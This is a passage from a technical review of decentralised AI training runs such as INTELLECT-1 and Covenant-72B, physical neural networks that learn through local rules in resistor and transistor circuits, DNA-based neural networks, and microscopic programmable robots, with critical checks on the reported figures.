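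The real deployments were much smaller, using thousands of chips. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. Quality comparisons for models without mixture-of-experts layers only go up to 9 billion parameters, far below the size of frontier models.

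A company could also use the method to add spare capacity for a few hours. In one test, the number of learners rose from four to sixteen for half the total computation. Training took 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% when ordinary training used the same extra chips. All of this is distributed training in the sense used here, since Google owns every machine and runs the synchroniser. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces exact synchronisation with gossip, in which learners mix their parameters so that they match only approximately. Its tests used models of up to about a billion parameters. Gossip needs no central synchroniser in principle, so it may suit projects with many owners better.

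### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

In late 2024, INTELLECT-1 became the first large model that independent contributors trained together across continents. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Thirty organisations and individuals supplied machines, and up to 14 nodes, each with eight H100 processors, ran at a time. The nodes exchanged updates every 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and rounded each number they sent from 32 bits to 8. The reported 400-fold reduction in traffic comes from exchanging updates 100 times less often and making each number a quarter of the size.

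Each exchange took between one and seven minutes. The processors spent 83% of their time computing when the nodes were on several continents, and 96% when all were in the United States. Connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason, so a program kept measuring them and rearranged the ring of nodes to avoid the slowest ones. A new node needed 30 to 60 minutes to download the model, and the others paused while it did.

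*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a model of 72 billion parameters trained with SparseLoCo on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Contributors needed no approval to join, but a validator scored their work and chose up to 20 of them for each round, with an average of 16.9. At least 70 took part over the whole run. They exchanged updates through a commercial storage service.

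The Covenant-72B run used SparseLoCo to compress the data its contributors exchanged 146-fold. SparseLoCo divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096, and the contributors sent only the 64 largest entries of each block. Each entry takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, compared with 131,072 bits for sending all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each. The contributors also synchronised only once every 30 steps.

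Lidin and colleagues report that each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second and downloads to 500. These figures are hard to reconcile. At 896 bits per block, one message is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload, and downloading the other 19 messages would take another ten minutes. The calculated times would be much closer to the reported 70 seconds if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times larger. If so, the run needed connections more typical of a data centre than of a home. INTELLECT-1's figures are consistent, since each node had to send about 19 gigabytes, which would take between 37 seconds and five minutes at the reported link speeds.

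Contributors needed far more computing hardware than an ordinary household has. Each had to hold a full copy of the model, whose 72 billion parameters take up 1,152 gigabytes at the 16 bytes per parameter that training usually requires. Lidin and colleagues expected every contributor to bring at least eight B200 processors, which are among Nvidia's most expensive.

The next table compares the result with INTELLECT-1 and two models that other organisations trained in conventional clusters. Compute is given in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on real numbers), using the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense.

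| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 0.6 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
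| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2 and K2 with less computation. But those models date from 2023 and 2024, and both were far behind the frontier by March 2026. Covenant-72B also trained on a newer collection of filtered web text, which may have made up for quality lost to the training method. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. A cleaner test would be to train the same model on the same data in one cluster, as Sarfi and colleagues did with a 512-million-parameter model. Still, the run shows that about 20 strangers at a time can train a usable model of this size.

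Although the software let anyone contribute, a small team of organisers still decided how the model was trained. They extended the training schedule when fewer contributors turned up than planned, and reduced the size of the shared updates from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled late in the run.

In November 2026 the company Core Automation reported a training run across sites about 9,000 miles apart. A signal takes at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre. A delay of this size makes almost no difference to a run that synchronises every 20 minutes, as Covenant-72B did. Two sites on opposite sides of the world can therefore train a model together nearly as well as two in the same country, if their links carry as much data.

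### Splitting the model during training

All the methods so far require each learner to hold a complete copy of the model. A home computer doesn't have enough memory to train a large model this way, since DeepSeek-V3 would need nearly 11 terabytes. The alternative is to give each machine a few layers and pass activations forwards and gradients backwards between machines, as A and B did. Epoch AI describes SWARM parallelism, a version that Ryabinin and colleagues proposed in 2023 for unreliable Internet nodes.

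During training, a machine can send results while it computes, as in BloomBee, so its links slow it down only if sending takes longer than computing. Larger models have an advantage here because of the square-cube law: doubling a model's width quadruples the computing time but only doubles the sending time. Suppose a machine computes for one second on a group of examples and needs four seconds to send the results, so it works at most a quarter of the time. If the model's width doubles, computing takes four seconds and sending takes eight, so the machine works half the time. After another doubling, both take 16 seconds and the link no longer slows the machine down.

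Doubling a model's width twice gives each layer about 16 times as many parameters, which the machine has to store. If the machine holds fewer layers to save memory, it computes for less time between transfers and loses part of the benefit of the extra width. Very wide models therefore suit slow links only if the machines at each end have enough memory.

Shrinking the activations helps machines of any size. Pluralis Research, a company working on this kind of training, restricts the activations to a small set of directions, so that far fewer numbers can describe them. Epoch AI reports that this makes them up to 100 times smaller, which would cut the four seconds in the example to as little as 0.04. Pluralis used the method to train a model with 8 billion parameters, and also trained one with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers' computers.

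Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to spread across distant machines. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Writing the solutions takes most of the processor time but requires little communication, since each machine sends back only finished text. Epoch AI notes that the machines can also work from parameters two to five updates old, so they can keep writing while a new version downloads.

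*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used this approach to train a 32-billion-parameter model on a network that anyone could join. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes wrote solutions, using four times as much computation as the nodes that updated the model. The volunteers improved an existing capable model, QwQ-32B, rather than creating one.

### How far decentralised training could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train models from scratch, about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so its training compute was also far below Grok 4's. Templar, the network that trained it, was the largest that Epoch AI found in operation. Templar's effective speed was 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times lower than that of a frontier data centre.

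From a tiny base, the largest decentralised training runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs recently grew about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year, so a thousandfold gap would close in five years. Epoch AI's figure is five and a half years.

Bandwidth probably won't stop this growth. Starting from INTELLECT-1, Epoch AI calculates that rounding to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the entries would allow a model eight times larger. Training it would take about 64 times as much compute, because larger models also need more data. Sending fragments during training could then double the model's size and quadruple the compute. Together, these steps would increase training compute from 6 × 10²² to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody has yet tested all the techniques together at that scale.

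Dividing the work among more nodes also wastes some of the compute. Using figures from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, so a run with eight nodes needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplies the compute needed by 1.5 again, a run with 10,000 nodes needs six times as much as a centralised one. Extrapolating from eight nodes to 10,000 is risky, and Douillard and colleagues found only a very small gain between eight learners and 64, which suggests that the true figure could be higher.

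It is harder to say who would supply the machines. Epoch AI uses two earlier networks, Folding@home and Bitcoin, as guides. Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which over 100 days would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is similar to the compute used for GPT-4 and above the European Union's 10²⁵ compute threshold, but well below what frontier models use. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. That much money would buy an AI site drawing about a gigawatt, which could carry out a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier model in 2025.

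The gap between the two estimates suggests how much payment could matter, since Bitcoin pays its participants and Folding@home relied mostly on goodwill. The Bitcoin figure is useful only as a comparison of spending, because mining chips can't train neural networks and miners don't need to exchange gradients.

Epoch AI concludes from these examples that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that the present rate of growth could last three to six years. Its own numbers seem to imply a shorter period, because a network growing 20-fold a year would grow 30-fold in just over a year and 3,000-fold in less than three. The networks would then reach their maximum size in less than the five years needed to catch up, which strengthens Epoch AI's view that decentralised runs won't reach the frontier this decade.

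Long is more optimistic, and argues that a network that rewards its participants could gather orders of magnitude more computing power than any single company. Enough hardware exists, since Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 15.7 million H100 processors worldwide and the largest data centre has less than 2% of them. But the network would have to pay owners more than they could earn by renting their processors elsewhere, while needing more compute than a centralised rival to train the same model. Prime Intellect, which organised INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2, trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised cluster.

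## Networks of physical elements that learn without a processor

The machines described so far compute by running programs on digital processors. In a physical neural network, a circuit or an elastic material settles into a state under its own physics, and that state contains the answer. In some of these networks, each element also adjusts itself, so no processor has to calculate gradients.

### Computing by settling

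Two resistors in a row are the smallest example. Suppose the top end is at 5 volts and the bottom end at 0, and call the voltage between them V. Current flows until V reaches the value at which the resistors give off the least heat. If their resistances are R₁ and R₂, the power they turn into heat is

P = (5 − V)² / R₁ + V² / R₂

This is smallest when V = 5 × R₂ / (R₁ + R₂), so two equal resistors give 2.5 volts. The circuit multiplies its input by a fraction, and changing either resistance changes that fraction. In a larger network, the voltages at some junctions are the inputs and the voltages at others are the outputs. The resistances act as parameters and the voltages as activations.

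Fischer and colleagues describe the same principle in elastic networks, which relax towards low internal stress, and in DNA strands, which pair in ways that lower their free energy.

### How to train a material

The most direct method is to train a digital model of the device with ordinary backpropagation and then copy the parameters to the device. This works only as well as the model matches the device. Suppose a device has one adjustable setting w and outputs 3w, but the model predicts 2w. If the target is 6, training in simulation sets w to 3, and the real device then outputs 9.

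Physics-aware backpropagation runs each input through the real device and uses the model only to work out how to change the settings. At w = 1 the device produces 3, which is too low, and the model correctly predicts that a higher w will raise the output. Training stops when the measured output is 6, at w = 2, even though the model is still wrong. The review *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model's gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction, and cites an optical network with 10,000 parameters trained this way.

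Local learning rules can work without the model. In equilibrium propagation, the system first settles with only its inputs applied. A small force then pulls the outputs towards the correct answer, and the system settles again. Each element changes according to the difference between its own condition in the two states. Coupled learning is similar but, instead of applying a force, holds the outputs at fixed values part of the way to the target. When the outputs are moved only very slightly, both methods approximate gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error that backpropagation makes possible.

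| Method | What processes the input | How it finds the updates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in simulation | Digital model | Backpropagation through the model | The device differs from the model |
| Physics-aware backpropagation | Real device | Backpropagation through the model, using measured outputs | Still needs a model and a computer |
| Trial adjustments | Real device | Changing parameters and measuring the effect | Training time grows with the number of parameters |
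| Equilibrium propagation, coupled learning | Real device, in two states | Each element compares the two states | The device must settle to a minimum, and the differences are small |

Momeni and colleagues want a training method that needs no model, is faster and cheaper than training a digital network, and tolerates differences between devices. They found no method that fully met any of these conditions or had matched backpropagation at scale. Equilibrium propagation had worked on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but only in simulation.

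### The University of Pennsylvania resistor network

Dillavou, Stern and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning*, built a circuit of 16 adjustable resistors that carries out coupled learning in hardware. The rule compares two states, but a circuit can be in only one state at a time, and storing the first would require memory. They therefore built two identical networks. The free network receives only the inputs. The clamped network receives the same inputs, and its outputs are also fixed at

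clamped output = η × target + (1 − η) × free output

where η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the nudge. Each connection, or edge, has one resistor in each network, and the two always have the same resistance. A few logic chips on the edge compare the voltage drop across the free resistor, F, with the drop across the clamped one, C. In its exact form the rule is

change in R = (γ / R²) × (C² − F²)

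where γ is a learning rate. The clamped network gives off more heat than the free one, because something is holding its outputs away from where they would settle. Raising a resistance reduces the heat from that edge, and does so most where the voltage drop is largest. The rule therefore narrows the gap in power between the two networks, and the gap closes when the free output equals the target.

The resistors in the laboratory had only 128 settings, 781 ohms apart, so the circuit used a simpler version of the learning rule. At each step, a resistance rose by one setting if the clamped voltage drop across it was larger than the free voltage drop, ignoring sign, and otherwise fell by one.

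For example, both resistors in the two-resistor circuit start at 50 kilohms, so the free output is 2.5 volts. If the target is 3.75 volts and η is 0.5, the clamped output is 3.125 volts.

| Resistor | Free drop | Clamped drop | Change in resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (5 volts to output) | 2.5 V | 1.875 V | Down, from 50 to 49.2 kilohms |
| Bottom (output to 0 volts) | 2.5 V | 3.125 V | Up, from 50 to 50.8 kilohms |

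The free output rises to 2.54 volts. The two resistances change in opposite directions, as they should, even though neither edge receives the target or the other edge's resistance. Without noise, 32 such steps would bring the resistances to 25 and 75 kilohms and the output to 3.75 volts.

Dillavou and colleagues changed the target every 100 steps, from 3.75 volts to 2.25, then 1, then back to 2.25, and the output followed. Near each target, noise hid differences of less than 0.01 volts, and some steps went the wrong way. Both resistances drifted while their ratio stayed nearly constant, so many sets of resistances can produce the same function.

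The full 16-edge network learned to produce 3 volts at three outputs from inputs of 5, 1 and 0 volts, and the squared error fell by a factor of more than 10,000. It also learned two linear equations in two variables. It could switch between seven tasks without a reset, but it quickly lost the ability to do the earlier ones.

In its best-known test, the network sorted iris flowers into three species from the length and width of their petals and sepals. It trained on 30 flowers and classified the other 120 with over 95% accuracy. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 98%.

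In the damage experiment, Dillavou and colleagues trained the network to produce set voltages at two outputs and removed one edge every 100 steps, five in all, deliberately choosing edges that mattered. The error usually jumped after a cut, but each time the remaining edges adjusted their resistances and brought it back down, even with nearly a third of the network gone. The task was easy for 16 edges because it fixed only two voltages, and training continued throughout. The experiment therefore shows that a network with spare edges can relearn after damage, not that it can keep working without further training.

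The updates are local, but the network still depends on a central supervisor, a computer with equipment for setting and measuring voltages. It selects the examples, applies the inputs, measures the free outputs and sets the clamped ones. A shared clock makes all the edges adjust at once, so adding edges does not make a training step longer. The supervisor's equipment limited training to between three and five steps a second, although the circuit settles within nanoseconds.

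### What a resistor network can't learn

On the iris test, the supervisor also averaged the network's outputs for each species and assigned every flower to the species with the closest average. Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra (2026), in *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning*, argue that this readout did most of the classifying. When they applied it directly to the flower measurements, without a network, it scored 97%. A single resistor that passed on only the petal width averaged 95.8% over 100 random divisions of the data. Its resistance made no difference, because the output voltage equalled the input.

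A larger network of the same kind would not help, because any network of ordinary resistors performs a single linear transformation. In simulations with 10 to 100 junctions, Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra found that larger networks did no better, and that training slightly reduced accuracy on average. The iris score is therefore poor evidence that the resistors learned to classify. This objection does not apply to the voltage tasks or the damage test, because they compare the outputs directly with their targets.

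Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra also point out that the logic formula in the 2022 paper reverses the learning rule. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because a circuit that followed it would have pushed the two-resistor network's output away from its targets, but the measured output reached them.

Their broader claim is that learning requires nonlinearity, amplification and suppression together. In a resistor network, the voltage at a junction with nothing else attached is an average of the neighbouring voltages, weighted by conductance G (the inverse of resistance):

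V = (G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …) / (G₁ + G₂ + …)

Each output of the network is an average of its inputs, so it can't exceed the largest input, and the network can't amplify a signal. Conductances are positive, so raising one input can't lower an output, and the network can't suppress a signal either. A digital network can do both because its weights can be numbers such as 3 or −3.

Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra tested this on two classes of points that lie on concentric circles. A linear network with the external readout reached 61% accuracy. A simulated nonlinear network averaged 53%, close to guessing, when its weights were small and positive and its units' output could only rise with their input. The average increased to 98% when the weights could be larger and the units' output could also fall as their input rose. The circuits they propose use powered amplifiers to imitate negative resistance, which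 would use up some of the energy that physical networks are meant to save. The circuits may also be hard to train on the device itself.

### Transistors in place of resistors

The Pennsylvania group had already addressed nonlinearity. Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Without a Processor*, replaced the resistors with transistors and increased the number of edges to 32. A transistor's conductance depends on a control voltage called the gate voltage, which a small capacitor stores:

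conductance ∝ gate voltage − 0.7 − average voltage at the two ends

The gate voltage is the learned parameter. The last term makes the network nonlinear because the signals passing through an edge also change its conductance.

The transistor network learned XOR, a function that no linear network can compute. The output should be −0.087 volts when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 when both are on or both are off. In a linear network, the outputs for "both off" and "both on" must have the same sum as the outputs for the two mixed cases. The target sums are 0 and −0.174 volts, so no setting of the resistors can produce the right outputs. The transistor network took about five seconds of training time to learn XOR, and about four seconds to fit a bent line through eight points.

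This circuit lacks amplification, one of Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra's three ingredients, because its transistors act as passive resistors. It does have suppression, because the XOR output is the voltage difference between two junctions, so an input that raises the second junction's voltage lowers the output. The XOR task doesn't need amplification because its inputs of 0.45 volts are larger than its targets. The result is therefore consistent with their argument, but it doesn't show how much a network without amplification can do.

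Once trained, the network reaches an answer in about a microsecond and uses 10 to 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per edge. Learning takes far more power, about 100 milliwatts per edge. The stored voltages fade over time, so Dillavou and colleagues expect later versions to need digital memory on each edge.

The 32-edge network has no clock, but a single switch turns learning on or off for every edge. A computer still supplies the examples and operates the switch.

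Learning from rewards requires more outside control. Dillavou and Mishra (2025), in *Physical Reinforcement Learning*, simulated transistor networks that chose actions in two small tasks, one with four states and the other on a grid of nine squares. Nobody has yet built this system. In each simulated task, eight out of ten trials ended with the best possible strategy. Something outside the network had to make the occasional random choice, pick the action with the highest output, and store the previous state to reapply it for the update.

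### Limits of precision

No two analogue components are exactly alike. In *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks*, Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2026) measured how these differences affect learning. The gate voltage on each edge should stop changing once the free and clamped networks agree, but it keeps drifting by about 2 volts per second of learning time, mainly because a chip on each edge outputs about 5 millivolts when it should output none.

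This drift, or bias, limits accuracy. On an edge with a typical drop of 100 millivolts, a difference of 1 millivolt between the two networks changes the gate voltage by only about 0.3 volts per second. The difference must reach about 8 millivolts before learning outpaces the drift. Below that, near the solution, the bias dominates, and the gate voltages drift among settings that solve the current task equally well until they reach the end of their range. When the group alternated between two tasks, drift during one ruined the settings for the other, whereas a perfect circuit would have found settings that suited both.

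Dillavou and colleagues' remedy, overclamping, keeps the nudge large and shortens each learning step as the error falls. Under the usual rule, when the error falls from 10 millivolts to 1, the nudge shrinks tenfold but the drift per step stays the same. With overclamping, the nudge stays at about 109 millivolts and each step lasts a tenth as long, so the drift shrinks with the error. The method doesn't require measuring each component's faults. In a test with eight points arranged in a circle, it separated the two classes without error even when the points were close together, a case the usual rule handled badly.

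The same remedy, overclamping, allowed the network to show double descent, a pattern seen in large digital models. As a model gains parameters relative to its training data, its error on new data first rises, because it fits the noise in its examples, and then falls again. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers couldn't change the size of their 32-edge network, so they varied the number of training points from 1 to 64 and mislabelled 7% of them. With overclamping, the error on new points peaked at about five training points and fell when there were fewer, a peak that did not appear without overclamping.

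This is weaker evidence for building bigger networks than it may seem. The measure that fell penalises large errors more than small ones, but the share of new points the network misclassified kept rising as the training data shrank. The network also behaved like a digital one with only seven or eight parameters, partly because its conductances can't be negative.

### Limits of scale

As of November 2026, the largest nonlinear network of this kind ever built had 32 edges, according to Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*. They simulated much larger ones using a detailed model of a commercial transistor. A simulated circuit with 147 transistors classified radar signals with 97.2% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for logistic regression. Another, with 1,247 transistors, recognised 98.06% of small images of handwritten digits, though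 linear classifiers score about 96% on these. The digit circuit was fairly tolerant of noise, and its accuracy stayed near 90% when every voltage reading had random errors of about 30 millivolts.

The largest simulated circuit, with 13,664 transistors, generated sentences about quantum mechanics. It selected each token from a vocabulary of 122, based on at most the seven tokens before it. At one setting, all its sentences were grammatical and 57% were not in the training text. But a digital language model had supplied the numbers that represented each token, and every transistor connected an input directly to an output, with no layers in between. LLaMA-2 13B, the earlier example of a language model, has about a million times as many parameters.

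Chip manufacturing could narrow this gap. Dillavou, Stern and colleagues estimated in 2022 that standard methods could fit 10 million edges into less than 10 square millimetres. About 1,300 such circuits would have as many edges as LLaMA-2 13B has parameters, but nobody has shown that local rules can train a network of that size.

Other kinds of hardware hold more parameters, but these are usually trained elsewhere. A memristor is a component that keeps its resistance after an electrical pulse sets it. In a grid of memristors, input voltages on the rows produce currents that add up along the columns, which multiplies the inputs by a whole table of weights at once. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) puts the limit for programmable resistive grids at about a million parameters per grid and under 100 million per chip. A frontier model has about a trillion parameters, so it would need at least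 10,000 such chips. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) describes a denser design based on flash memory, with 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, a trillion weights would cover about a fifth of a square metre.

Analogue chips of this general type have come closest to running language models. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a chip that runs ALBERT, a small model that analyses text but isn't designed to write it. The chip was built to run models that are already trained, so it does not show a material training itself.

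Photonic networks compute with light, and their weights are the settings of components that split and recombine beams. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to a 2017 chip that recognised spoken vowels. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal, 2026) reports 94.49% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* also discusses a study of optical language models, which only modelled their accuracy and energy use. The study found that light saves energy mainly when models and batches are large.

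Li and Mao's *Topological mechanical neural networks as classifiers through in situ backpropagation learning* (2025) derives a local learning rule for mechanical networks that sort vibrations into two classes and tolerate damage. *In situ local learning of dynamic network materials* (2026) reports a material that learns to classify vowels, and *In-memory phononic learning toward cognitive mechanical intelligence* (2025) cites mechanical structures that recognise handwritten digits. Even the digit task has only ten possible answers, far fewer than the tens of thousands of tokens a language model can output at each step.

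## Molecular and microscopic components

The parts of a learning system can be as small as molecules. In September 2025, Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian of Caltech described in *Nature* a mixture of DNA strands that learned from examples to tell handwritten digits apart. Microscopic devices with onboard processors are much larger, about a third of a millimetre long, and follow programs that people write.

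### How DNA strands compute

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, written A, C, G and T. A pairs with T and C pairs with G, so two strands with matching sequences bind to form a double helix.

In DNA strand displacement, one strand releases another from a double helix. One strand of the helix is longer than its partner, so a few of its nucleotides, called the toehold, remain unpaired. An incoming strand that matches the longer one binds to the toehold, then pairs with the rest one nucleotide at a time until the old partner comes off. The freed strand can then displace others. Cherry (2024), in *Molecular Pattern Recognition and Supervised Learning in DNA-based Neural Networks*, explains that longer toeholds make the reaction faster. Two extra nucleotides speed it up about a hundredfold.

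In 2018 Cherry and Qian used these reactions to recognise handwritten digits on a 10-by-10 pixel grid. Each pixel has its own strand, and the input is a mixture of the strands for the digit's 20 dark pixels. Each weight is the concentration of a molecule that links one pixel to one digit. If a pixel's strand is present, it converts all the matching weight molecules into an intermediate strand, so the amount produced equals the weight. If the pixel's strand is absent, no intermediate is produced, which is equivalent to multiplying the weight by zero. Other molecules then convert all the intermediates for one digit into a single kind of strand, whose concentration is that digit's weighted sum.

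The network finds the largest sum through a winner-take-all competition. Annihilator molecules each bind one sum strand from each of two digits and turn both into waste, until only one kind of sum strand remains. A slower reaction then amplifies the remaining strands to a fixed level, which produces a fluorescent signal.

In Cherry's example, the letters L and T each have five dark squares on a 3 by 3 grid. If the input is an L with its last square missing, four of its squares match the L and two match the T. Annihilation removes two units of each strand, leaving two of the L strand, so the network outputs L.

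Concentrations can't be negative, and neither can the conductances in a resistor network. *Pattern recognition in living cells through the lens of machine learning* (Britto Bisso, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of negative weights as a limitation of these DNA circuits. The competition partly makes up for it, because evidence for one digit cancels evidence for another.

An ordinary computer did all the learning for the 2018 network. To distinguish 6 from 7, it averaged a hundred examples of each digit and kept the 20 most common pixels. Cherry and Qian then mixed the weight molecules in proportion to those averages. The average weight was 5 nanomolar (5 billionths of a mole per litre) in a 200-microlitre well, so although the reacting parts are single molecules, representing one weight took about 600 billion copies of a molecule on average.

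The network distinguished 6 from 7 even when 30 of the 100 pixels differed from the stored pattern. But Cherry chose the 36 test images from the 90% that the network should have separated comfortably. A larger version, with 305 kinds of molecule, sorted nine digits and gave the right answer for 99 chosen images. Cherry calculated that its weights could recognise only 47% of the digits in the database, fewer than half of those by a safe margin. The experiments are good evidence that the chemistry does the arithmetic correctly, but weak evidence that it can recognise handwritten digits.

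### Learning in the test tube

The 2025 network forms its own weights, which Caltech describes as molecular wires that training examples switch on. Each example combines the strands for a digit's pixels with a label for the digit. *DNA Circuits That Learn* (Huang and Noh, 2025) reports that these examples build up activator strands specific to each digit, which then produce working weights. In Cherry's design, the amount of activator for a weight limits how much signal it can pass on, so the network stores its memory as concentrations.

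For example, if ten images of a 6 each release the same amount of activator for every dark pixel, a pixel that is dark in nine of them ends up with nine times as much activator as a pixel that is dark in only one. The result is close to the average that the computer calculated in 2018. Unlike coupled learning in resistor networks, this procedure doesn't compare the network's answer with the correct one, so it can't weaken a connection in response to a mistake.

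After training, the network classifies new 100-bit patterns through the same kind of competition as before. Caltech reports that the mixture contains more than a thousand types of strand, each designed to react only with particular partners. Cherry's thesis lists tests on three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 3 and 4, and 6 and 7. The project took seven years, and the researchers had to abandon their first design and start over.

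Huang and Noh say the reactions take minutes to hours. In 2018 Qian told IEEE Spectrum that recognising one pattern took several hours, and that arranging the molecules on scaffolds might reduce this to minutes.

Qian reports in *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks* that the same set of molecules can learn different sets of patterns, so a fresh tube of the mixture can learn the digits 3 and 4 instead of 0 and 1. Retraining a used tube is harder. Huang and Noh consider it possible in principle but describe current circuits as "use-once".

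*Environment-adaptive molecular neural networks enabled by heterogeneous threshold DNA neuron* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose connections respond to acidity. When the solution is acidic enough, part of each weight molecule folds into a triple helix, which brings the toehold next to the sequence that the input strand must match. In a less acidic solution, the toehold and that sequence stay apart and the connection does not work. The sequence of the folding part determines how acidic the solution must be, so different connections can switch on at different acidity levels.

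The network takes images of 8 by 8 pixels. It distinguishes digits from letters in a neutral solution, where 64 of its 256 connections are active, and distinguishes between 0, 9, A and Z in an acidic one, where all 256 are active. Xiong and colleagues tested it on 20 images, using weights that an ordinary computer had calculated beforehand. The network adapts by switching between these two preset classifications, and does not learn from its inputs.

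| | 2018 network | 2025 network | 2026 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100 bits | 100 bits | 64 bits |
| Categories | Up to nine | Two at a time | Two or four, depending on acidity |
| Source of the weights | Ordinary computer | Examples added to the tube | Ordinary computer |
| What changes after mixing | Nothing | The weights, during training | Which connections are active |

### How slowly molecules carry signals

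DNA strands in a tube move by diffusion, drifting at random as water molecules collide with them. The typical time to drift a distance x along one direction is

t = x² / 2D

where D, the diffusion coefficient, is roughly 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second for a short strand in water. Because the distance is squared, travelling ten times as far takes a hundred times as long.

| Distance | DNA strand | Radio or light |
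|---|---|---|
| 1 micrometre | 5 milliseconds | 0.000003 nanoseconds |
| 1 millimetre | 83 minutes | 0.003 nanoseconds |
| 1 centimetre | 5.8 days | 0.03 nanoseconds |

A radio signal could travel halfway round the Earth in about 67 milliseconds, and in that time a DNA strand drifts less than 4 micrometres.

In a well-mixed tube at 10 nanomolar, neighbouring copies of a strand are about half a micrometre apart, a distance they can drift in under 2 milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a collision with the right partner that leads to a reaction. At Cherry's rate for binding to an annihilator, this wait averages 50 seconds. The amplifying reaction is about a hundred times slower, so it takes around 83 minutes. Higher concentrations would shorten the wait but also speed up unwanted reactions.

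Diffusion is fast enough within a small, well-mixed volume, but far too slow to connect distant volumes. A larger chemical system would need flowing liquid to carry its strands, or a way to convert their signals into light or electricity.

### Microscopic robots

Microscopic robots can receive signals by light, but they need room for electronics. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a swimming robot that measures 210 by 340 by 50 micrometres and has solar cells, temperature sensors, a processor and memory. The solar cells produce 75 nanowatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the power a smartwatch uses, according to Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World's Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025).

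The robot's memory holds 32 instructions of 11 bits and 16 data values of 8 bits, and its processor holds four more values. The total is 512 bits, enough for 64 characters of plain text. Smaller transistors would allow more memory but would also leak more current than the solar cells can supply. To save memory, the designers gave common actions, such as measuring the temperature or moving for a set number of cycles, a single instruction each.

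One lamp powers the robots and another programs them with flashes. Each program starts with a passcode, which can address all the robots or only those of one type. A robot can then work without further instructions. In one test, a robot swam in an arc when its surroundings became colder and turned on the spot when they became warmer, which led it towards warmth. A robot can also report a temperature by moving in a coded pattern, which researchers read with a camera and microscope.

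The robots can't send messages directly to one another, although Lassiter and colleagues suggest that a central controller could relay information between them. They had two robots follow different instructions, but tested most robots individually. Their experiments show that a microscopic device can sense, compute and act, and that an outside controller can direct several such devices, but not that a large group can organise itself.

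Penn Engineering says the robots cost a penny each. Lassiter and colleagues calculate that each robot costs just under a dollar at the price they paid, and they expect a cost of a penny only in commercial production.

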